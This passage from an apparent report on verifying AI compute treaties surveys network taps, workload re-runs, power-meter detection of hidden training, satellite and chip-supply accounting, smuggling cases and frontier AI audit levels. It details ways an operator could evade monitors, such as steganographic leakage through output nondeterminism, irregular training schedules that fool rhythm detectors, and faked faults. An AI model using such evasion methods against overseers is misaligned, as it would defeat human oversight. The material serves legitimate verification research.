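Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify the tap in more detail. They did not build one and say the design still needs empirical validation. They mention a Python simulation that processed about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built devices that clean up network traffic at about 100 gigabits a second, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem.

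For a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately high, because it assumes that the operator sends every token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging and compresses nothing.

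Sending one token at a time would also make the hashes less private. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the auditor could hash every possible message and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

The device also has to stop the operator from smuggling results out inside ordinary traffic. It would overwrite the parts of each message that the sender can normally choose, using random numbers that both sides help generate, and release messages on a fixed schedule. The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers, because the auditor may be unable to reproduce them exactly.

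### Running the work again

Two computers can run the same AI job correctly and get slightly different results. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 plus 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip and its software.

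An auditor who insists on an exact match needs a record of everything that affects the order of the arithmetic. According to Cankaya, the record must include the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, so the record would be small. Cankaya has written a program that reproduces the original arithmetic for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but has not yet made it efficient.

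The alternative is to accept small differences, which would let the operator hide some messages in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much tolerance honest training needs. In their scheme, a customer pays a cloud provider to adapt an existing model and specifies the data and procedure. The provider saves the model at regular intervals and commits to the saved versions. A committee then retrains the model from the start of each of some randomly selected intervals.

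The committee calculates gradients, the numbers that training uses to adjust the weights, for both the model it has just retrained and the version the provider saved. The interval fails if the two sets of gradients differ by more than honest runs on different chips normally do.

Su and colleagues calibrated this limit on ten types of chip from two manufacturers, using four models that process text or images. They set the limit from the first 100 training steps and tested it on the next 3,000, where it wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. When they made the limit three times looser and reused it with different data, settings or chips, it wrongly rejected at most 1.1%. None of the five kinds of attack they tried succeeded, and the checks added 14.3% to the computing required.

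This is good evidence that an auditor can re-run small training jobs on mixed hardware. An arms control auditor would have a harder task. The customer in this scheme already knows the data and the procedure, but an AI company under inspection chooses both and wants to keep them secret. A successful re-run, like a cryptographic proof of training, can't rule out a second training run on other chips.

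### Accounting for the rest of the machines' time

To rule out an undeclared job, the auditor has to show that the chips had no spare capacity for it. In 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the declared jobs needed 500,000 of them, the operator must explain the other 220,000. Idle time and breakdowns will account for some of these, but the auditor can't assume they account for all.

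Spare time on a chip can also hold more work than its length suggests. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations common in AI training. If declared 16-bit work takes up at least 60% of a chip's time, the remaining time could hold 8-bit work equal to up to 80% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

Cankaya suggests checking memory as well as time. The auditor could fill a machine's free memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it. If the operator had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden job, the answer would arrive late. Reading from a server's own memory takes up to about 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes at least 1,000. Cankaya knows of no experiment in which anyone has told servers apart this way over a network.

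The draft only sketches how to account for computing resources, pending other people's unpublished work. This is a serious gap, since taps and re-running alone can't show that nothing else ran.

### How much work can a power meter rule out?

Every computation uses electricity, and an operator can't easily forge the readings of a meter that the auditor owns. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter could rule out. The main difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. On an A100, it differed by a factor of 13.5 between number formats and by a factor of almost two depending on the data.

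Let *h* be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work, measured as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed either of two limits:

energy limit = [*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀) + *w*] / *c*

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *g*

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, and *c* is the least a hidden operation might use. The variable *w* is the uncertainty about a chip's idle power, spread over all the operations it could perform, and *g* is the speed of the hidden number format relative to the declared one.

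For declared 16-bit work on the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured *r*₁ as 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), *r*₀ as 1.10 and *c* as 0.51. These values give a *w* of about 0.13, and *g* is 2. As *h* rises, the energy limit rises, because more declared work provides more cover, while the time limit falls. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, where both are about 1.16. Hidden work equal to about 116% of everything the chip could have done in the declared format could therefore go undetected by the meter.

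This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, and because the hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment only multiplied zeros, which is useless. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, and in one pair, the jobs differed by hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

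The bound becomes much tighter if the auditor knows more, as the table shows. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
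| The chip was never cold and idle during the measurement | 0.059 |

The second row requires the auditor to know how fast the operator's chip was running, and no method of measuring this from outside is ready to use. If the auditor doesn't know the speed, re-running the declared work leaves the bound at about 1. The value of 0.34 also assumes that the auditor's chips use nearly the same energy as the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues tested only individual A100s, and they read the energy from each chip's own counter instead of an external meter. They expect an external meter to leave more uncertainty.

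### Recognising training from its rhythm

A power meter may be better for identifying the kind of work than the amount. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Because they do this in step, the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with each cycle. Answering users' requests produces no such regular pattern.

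*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre and looked for this rhythm with a sonar method that can follow a slowly changing frequency. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Simpler tests for a fixed frequency did much worse, and the better one's detection rate fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. A simple meter would be enough, since the method needs only two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second.

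Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of disguising training. Only one often worked, which was to make the training schedule extremely irregular. The most effective version escaped detection in 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the auditor would still catch 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, but nearly all of the rest would escape this test however long it continued. In an experiment with a small language model, this disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93%.

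No measurements from a real data centre support these detection rates. The simulated training follows published descriptions of power use, but Kimpson and colleagues devised their own model of ordinary AI services and did not check it against real recordings. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand to help the electricity grid could also remove the rhythm. The auditor would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves.

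### Comparing the current with a recording

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses real measurements, but from a single Nvidia H200 chip running a model with only 168 million parameters. A coil clamped around a supply cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of different workloads and built a monitor using only the declared ones, without needing any examples of training. The monitor then flagged anything that looked different from the declared workloads.

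The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually about three seconds after they began. The shortest episode lasted 5.1 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about 29 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but with so little data, the true rate during active work could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

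The method depends on an authentic reference, as the comparison of nuclear warheads does. If the auditor's recording leaves out a kind of declared work, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, and the auditor will notice the mistake. If the recording includes hidden training, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recording and then test the monitor on work known to be training. This test would have exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. However, a monitor can pass a test with obvious training and still miss training that looks more like the declared work. The recording should also cover several days, because references made from a few minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of declared work on other days.

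### Where the three power studies agree and conflict

Tom Kimpson led all three studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. They all suggest that physical measurements are most useful when the operator has to declare its work in detail. A detailed declaration narrows the range of energy that honest work could use and gives the auditor something to compare the readings with.

Two of the papers seem to disagree about power meters, but they use different measurements. One uses only total energy and finds that a meter limits hidden work only weakly. The other uses the timing of rises and falls in power and finds that a meter can detect hidden training. An operator might therefore keep its total energy plausible while the timing of its power use still reveals hidden training.

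The disagreement matters more if an agreement allows small training runs and forbids large ones. The rhythm shows that training is probably happening, but not how big the run is. The auditor would have to judge the size from total energy, which is weak evidence.

The studies also differ in what an alarm means. The current monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Those alarms are correct if the operator has to declare all work, but they would be useless under a rule that forbids only training. The rhythm detector is designed to detect training, but other regular jobs, such as processing a large batch of documents, can also trigger it. Nobody has yet tested either method on a real cluster.

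### What each method has to trust

Features inside the chip could give the most direct evidence, but the operator has the chip, and the auditor may not trust its manufacturer. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design in a way that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because the auditor can supply them, but they create other problems.

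| Source of evidence | What the auditor has to trust | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The chip's design, manufacture and software, and its protection against tampering | Work on chips that lack the features |
| Network taps | The taps, and the guards and inspections that rule out other connections | Work whose results stay inside |
| Power and current sensors | The sensors and their wiring, and the model or recording of honest work | What the work was for, and often how much there was |
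| Re-running declared work | The auditor's own computer, and the link between the data and the original job | Jobs that nobody declared |

Baker and colleagues favour several layers, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three layers each missed a violation 30% of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But the failures may be related. A corrupt guard who let the operator install a secret cable could also let someone move a sensor, and a false declaration could mislead both the people re-running the work and those setting up the current monitor.

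### Fault or violation?

A check in Cankaya's design can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, the check fails outright. If re-running a job gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault. If the sealed computers get different results, they release none, and the two sides have to investigate.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day, based on Meta's published experience of training a model on 16,384 chips. Even if failures were independent and the auditor knew the true average, the daily number would typically vary by about ten, so five faked failures would not stand out on any one day. Over 30 days, five a day would add 150 to an expected total of 2,880. That total would normally vary by about 54, so the auditor would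 have good reason to ask questions.

False alarms also build up with repeated checks. A 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording means about three false alarms a day at every site. For re-run training, Su and colleagues report an average false-rejection rate of 0.055% when they reused their looser limit. If errors were independent, an honest company facing 500 such checks would have about a 24% chance of failing at least one.

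Even the day-long test for disguised training would produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose an auditor runs it every day at each of 100 data centres. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 37 false alarms a year. If one data centre carried out one disguised training run that year, and the test had an 87% chance of detecting it, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

An alarm should therefore lead to further checks before anyone makes an accusation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but may have an innocent explanation. An auditor could first test the sensor with a known workload and rerun the job on another machine, where a random fault is unlikely to recur. If the anomaly remained, the auditor could ask for the records from just before and after it, and then send inspectors.

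Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults and agree on steps of this kind before using it, but leaves open what an investigation would involve. That is partly a political question, and Iraq's missing records showed that the answer can matter a great deal.

Either side could also exploit the uncertainty. An operator could blame a violation on a broken chip, and a dishonest auditor could make its own computer fail on purpose, because each deliberate failure can reveal one bit of secret information. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and treat a higher number as suspicious. The limit would not identify which faults were deliberate, but it would restrict how often either side could use faults as an excuse.

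## Finding undeclared sites, chips and owners

Even perfect monitoring of the chatbot company's declared data centres would miss training in a building that a subsidiary rents in its own name. To find it, the auditor needs a second list of data centres, made without relying on the company's declarations. The auditor can draw on photographs and on information from electricity companies, planning offices, chip suppliers, landlords and staff. Baker and colleagues point out that chips may also be hidden inside a data centre the auditor already knows about. They suggest copying nuclear inspectors, who compare a facility's declared design with the building during construction to check for hidden rooms.

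### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the usual signs of a large AI data centre: a big hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of backup generators, an electrical substation, and cooling equipment topped with fans. A similar hall with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. An analyst needs images with pixels covering 50 centimetres or less to identify these features. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

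Images can expose a false claim about a known site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at the 100-megawatt data centre it was building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and later ones suggest the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and its earlier claim to have broken ground was accurate.

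Finding an unknown site is much harder, because many data centres look like any other large building. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones can fit inside ordinary commercial buildings. Colossus, a data centre in Memphis run by the AI company xAI, has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 50 megawatts would supply about 33,000 chips. Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of only thousands of chips, and 5,000 would need just 7.5 megawatts. Satellites could therefore miss a cluster several times larger than that.

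Ordinary images also show little of what happens once a building is finished. Cars in the car park suggest that staff are there, but not that the chips are running. The satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can produce heat images with 3.5-metre pixels. These might help distinguish a working data centre from an empty hall, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves that for future research.

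### Power, cooling and permits

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of very large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its Frontier Data Centers Hub covered more than a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025. One method is to count a site's cooling units and identify their type, which indicates how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so this cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the site can use.

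Estimating power from cooling equipment gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that is 133,000 to 333,000 chips, so an analyst couldn't tell from cooling equipment alone whether the site had an extra 100,000. An analyst can count the fans in an image but can't see how fast they turn. Some of Amazon's data centres may not show any clear cooling equipment.

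Electricity companies have better figures. The Memphis utility published a map of the substations at xAI's Colossus site, marking one at 8 megawatts and a planned one at 150. A third substation looked about the same size as the planned one, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts. These records come from a third party, and meter readings would show how much power the site used.

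Large AI data centres often have their own substations, but a 7.5-megawatt site could be mistaken for a factory, and a site with its own generators might take little power from the grid. Water bills could reveal a site that uses evaporative cooling, which takes roughly 1,800 to 2,900 litres an hour for each megawatt, or at least 430,000 litres a day for a 10-megawatt site. Other cooling systems use almost no water.

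Auditors can use building and environmental permits to learn what should be on a site. xAI's permits in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. A permit can apply to a site of any size, but it records only what the builder told the authorities. A tenant who installs chips in an existing industrial building may not need a new permit.

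### Counting chips

Clusters too small for satellites might still show up as a gap in the supply of chips. For one country, the sum is:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − in known installations − retired

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough global accounting for 2024 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Epoch AI estimates total sales mainly from Nvidia's revenue and average prices. The figures for individual buyers come from the research firm Omdia.

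| | Hopper chips, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sold worldwide | about 2,700,000 |
| Bought by Microsoft | −485,000 |
| Bought by Meta | −224,000 |
| Bought by Amazon | −196,000 |
| Bought by Google | −169,000 |
| Bought by Oracle | −125,000 |
| Left over | about 1,500,000 |

Subtracting all 200,000 of Colossus's chips would still leave 1.3 million. Most of these presumably have ordinary owners, such as smaller cloud companies, universities and Chinese firms that bought the weaker versions Nvidia could legally sell them. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the chips it can't assign to a major owner, and it doesn't explicitly model the number of chips smuggled into China.

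Errors in the other terms could also hide a large cluster. A 1% error in the sales estimate is 27,000 chips. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which is 116,000 more than Omdia's estimate. Meta may have changed its plans, but the difference is more than half the size of Colossus. If 2% of the chips had broken without anyone recording it, another 54,000 would be missing. To rule out a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips, the auditor would have to get the whole sum right to within about 0.2% of sales. The problem is growing, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

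Some of the estimates also depend on the same list they would be used to check. Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns from the capacity of xAI's known data centres. This is a reasonable way to estimate the total, but it could never reveal a secret xAI site.

An official auditor could avoid much of this uncertainty by following individual chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the owners and locations of randomly chosen chips, from the factory until they are destroyed. The auditor could draw the sample from the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. If 5,000 of the 2.7 million chips had gone to a hidden cluster, a random check of 2,000 would have more than a 97% chance of including at least one of them. This is far more sensitive than subtracting totals, because an error of 100,000 in the estimate of Meta's purchases no longer matters.

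The auditor would still have to explain each missing chip. If 2% of chips had been broken or lost innocently, the sample would contain about 40 of them and only about four from the hidden cluster. Owners would therefore need to keep their broken chips or have someone witness their destruction. Chips would be difficult to trace if they were sold before the scheme began or if their manufacturer refused to share its records. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers, but an auditor outside China would need Chinese records to identify those customers.

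### Smuggled chips

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Any figure in that range would fit easily into the unexplained 1.3 million.

Criminal cases give firmer numbers, but only for smuggling that someone noticed. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly concealed one such diversion. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors in another case have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips.

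The Southeast Asian data-centre company Megaspeed shows how a supplier can lose track of its products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after the company resisted inspections of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed went on to import $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). That would buy about 21,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips at the price of Google's reported order, which was about $15 billion for 400,000. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, so its own decision to stop may not have been enough to keep its chips from Megaspeed.

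The US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In December the department linked the company to a multibillion-dollar smuggling scheme (Farrell, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Neither the investigation nor the link proves that Megaspeed broke the law.

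Reporters have also worked backwards from a machine to its source. Bloomberg traced a restricted Nvidia rack in a Shanghai data centre to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026). Gigabyte is looking into the reports (Deccan Chronicle, *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China*, 2026). This is the same test as picking goods from a warehouse floor and looking for them in the records, and it can reveal a diversion that appears on no list. Tom's Hardware reports that the firm at the centre of the controversy has announced an audit of its own inventory, but this is unlikely to reveal chips it never listed.

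### Checking a chip's location

Recent Nvidia chips can prove their identity with a secret key, which could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out Shanghai, which is nearly four times as far. An operator can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

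This method can place a chip in a region but not in a specific building. It also fails if someone copies the secret key, and a chip that never connects to the internet won't reply. The auditor would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit, although a broken chip wouldn't reply either.

The American chip industry's public doubts about whether such checks are feasible conflict with what Nvidia reportedly told a congressman in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia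 did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

The proposed Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the bill includes the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

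The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location signals. A version that a House committee passed in March gave the government up to a year to require some security mechanism on exported chips, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could rearrange its chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Newsroom America reports that the draft also allows companies to submit attestations, in which case auditors would again be relying on the company's word.

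### Owners, tenants and parent companies

Even a complete map of the world's AI chips wouldn't show which ones the chatbot company uses. One company may own the building and another the chips, while a cloud provider runs the machines and rents them to a contractor working for the chatbot company. The chips' owner may be a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold a single project, often so that lenders can claim the project's assets if it fails.

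An auditor can look for signs of such an arrangement in leases, loan agreements and invoices, because someone pays for the electricity and someone receives the finished model. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as a supplementary check because conspirators can forge documents, though forgery is riskier if staff can report it.

Public information often doesn't show who runs a data centre. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched country by country with an AI search tool, then read the sources themselves, and stopped in the third quarter of 2024.

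| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Nobody identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies therefore run between 48% and 84% of these projects by value, depending on who runs the unidentified ones. An auditor who looked only inside the United States would miss a lot of computing that American companies control. The American government could ask those companies for records, since states claim some authority over their own companies abroad.

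Announcements often don't name the operator, so a missing name isn't evidence of concealment. The catalogue is a sample of publicly reported projects, and Richardson and colleagues warn that some countries deliberately underreport theirs. The researchers use investment as a stand-in for computing power, which costs more in some places than in others.

Ownership registers fill only some of these gaps. Britain's public register names people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, so five owners with 20% each might not appear. In the European Union, a 2022 court ruling ended general public access to similar registers, though people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, can apply. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so only some foreign companies that do business there still have to report. None of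 these registers records which computers a company rents.

A new American export rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, takes account of who owns a data centre's customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

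"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share their work over a network count together, and the rule still applies if the customers change after the export. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in the United States.

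The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese under this rule. But the rule relies on the exporter knowing who the customers are. A front company could still pass if it has no formal link to its real customer, or if its owners hide behind several layers of companies. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving customers covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence. Their applications should give the government a list of sites, but the list will omit any that don't apply.

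### People who know about the site

A secret data centre needs people to build, supply and run it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from these people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three could reveal a site that satellites and chip counts would miss. For example, a government that built a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one there.

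In a whistleblower programme of this kind, employees would regularly visit an office that the auditor controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could compare the company's declarations with what they knew of their own work. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance what employees could reveal. Rewards could encourage reports, and paying only for allegations that the auditor confirms would discourage false ones.

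Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely, which would lower the chance further. If AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know about the project.

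Interviews could expose people who are trying to hide something if their answers contradict each other or the records. Well-prepared liars might avoid contradictions, and the company might send impostors. To spot impostors, auditors could check whether interviewees have published research or know what their supposed jobs require. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the company's cooperation, but outsiders may be unable to check the agencies' claims.

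Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three methods unclear, and the 18 expert interviews they conducted for their report can't settle the question. They found the experts through their own professional networks, earlier papers and recommendations from other interviewees, and asked them to point out mistakes and omissions in the draft framework or to answer narrow technical questions. Some interviewees also saw draft figures, which may have steered their answers.

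Interviews like these are useful for finding errors and gathering facts that specialists know. One hardware security researcher said that only a handful of American groups do very good work on attacking chips, and that they know each other. An auditor might therefore be able to give most people who could sabotage chips a chance to report it. But interviews with 18 hand-picked experts can't show what most experts think, let alone how often a whistleblower would come forward. Baker and colleagues list interviewees with backgrounds in academia, industry and nonprofits, but none in weapons inspection or intelligence.

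### Political will and the risk of abuse

One could argue that finding chips and data centres is mainly a political problem. Manufacturers know what they sell, electricity companies know whom they supply, and governments could require both to share this information with an auditor. If Foster's account is right, Nvidia could already build location checks. Harack and colleagues support part of this view, concluding that states could already verify many kinds of AI agreement and that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable within about five years of serious effort.

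This seems right for large new sites and newly made chips, but less so for small clusters. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so auditors would have to find small sites too. Political agreement wouldn't make those sites visible from space or recover lost records of old chips. Tracing new chips and listening to staff would still help, because small sites also need chips and people. If developers could train on thousands of ordinary home computers, even tracing AI chips would miss those machines.

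Wider tracking also gives the auditor more power, which it could misuse. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, and a government able to locate every computer could use the system against critics or competitors. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to large collections of AI chips, partly to keep governments out of people's own computers. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could abuse them.

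The danger is greater if the tracking system can also switch chips off. Under some proposals, a chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, so a hidden data centre would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's legitimate work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the audited party issue its own licences while the auditor watches. The auditor would learn which chips were in use but couldn't turn them off.

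## What audits of AI developers can check today

Audits of AI developers use almost none of the equipment designed for data centres. An outside evaluator typically gets some confidential documents and a few weeks' access to one new model over the internet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on such an audit and what a stricter one would involve. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

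| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of one system, plus a few confidential documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
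| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

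Only an AAL-4 audit should be able to rule out serious deception by the developer. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, including large undeclared training runs, but a developer that corrupted the monitoring equipment could still avoid detection. At AAL-2, the auditor can expose cherry-picked results by repeating a sample of the developer's own tests. An AAL-1 auditor would miss any deliberate concealment.

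At AAL-1, an auditor could read the chatbot company's policy on customers' conversations and ask staff whether they follow it. An AAL-2 auditor could also read some of the training data. Neither auditor would learn of a training run that the company had hidden.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it for all leading developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Those dates look ambitious because many of the hardware checks that AAL-4 needs exist only as designs and small experiments.

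They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer has many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, so a correct finding about the public chatbot may not hold for the company as a whole. A small change, such as connecting a model to a new tool, can also make a finding outdated within days.

Most of their eight recommendations concern the auditing profession. They recommend accrediting auditors, publicly assessing audit quality, and creating an oversight body modelled on the one for American financial auditors. They also want governments to protect good-faith auditors from lawsuits, require audits of the AI they buy, and decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks. The other two are to research AAL-3 and AAL-4 and to run early trials of both.

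Few people have the skills to audit AI developers, and many of those who do own shares in AI companies. An auditor might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit far larger than its fee. Rigid rules could reduce audits to box-ticking, and loose ones would let companies choose a lenient auditor. Auditors also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in the Gujarat pollution trial, is one possible remedy for the financial dependence.

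### Two reports from 2026

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. It received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

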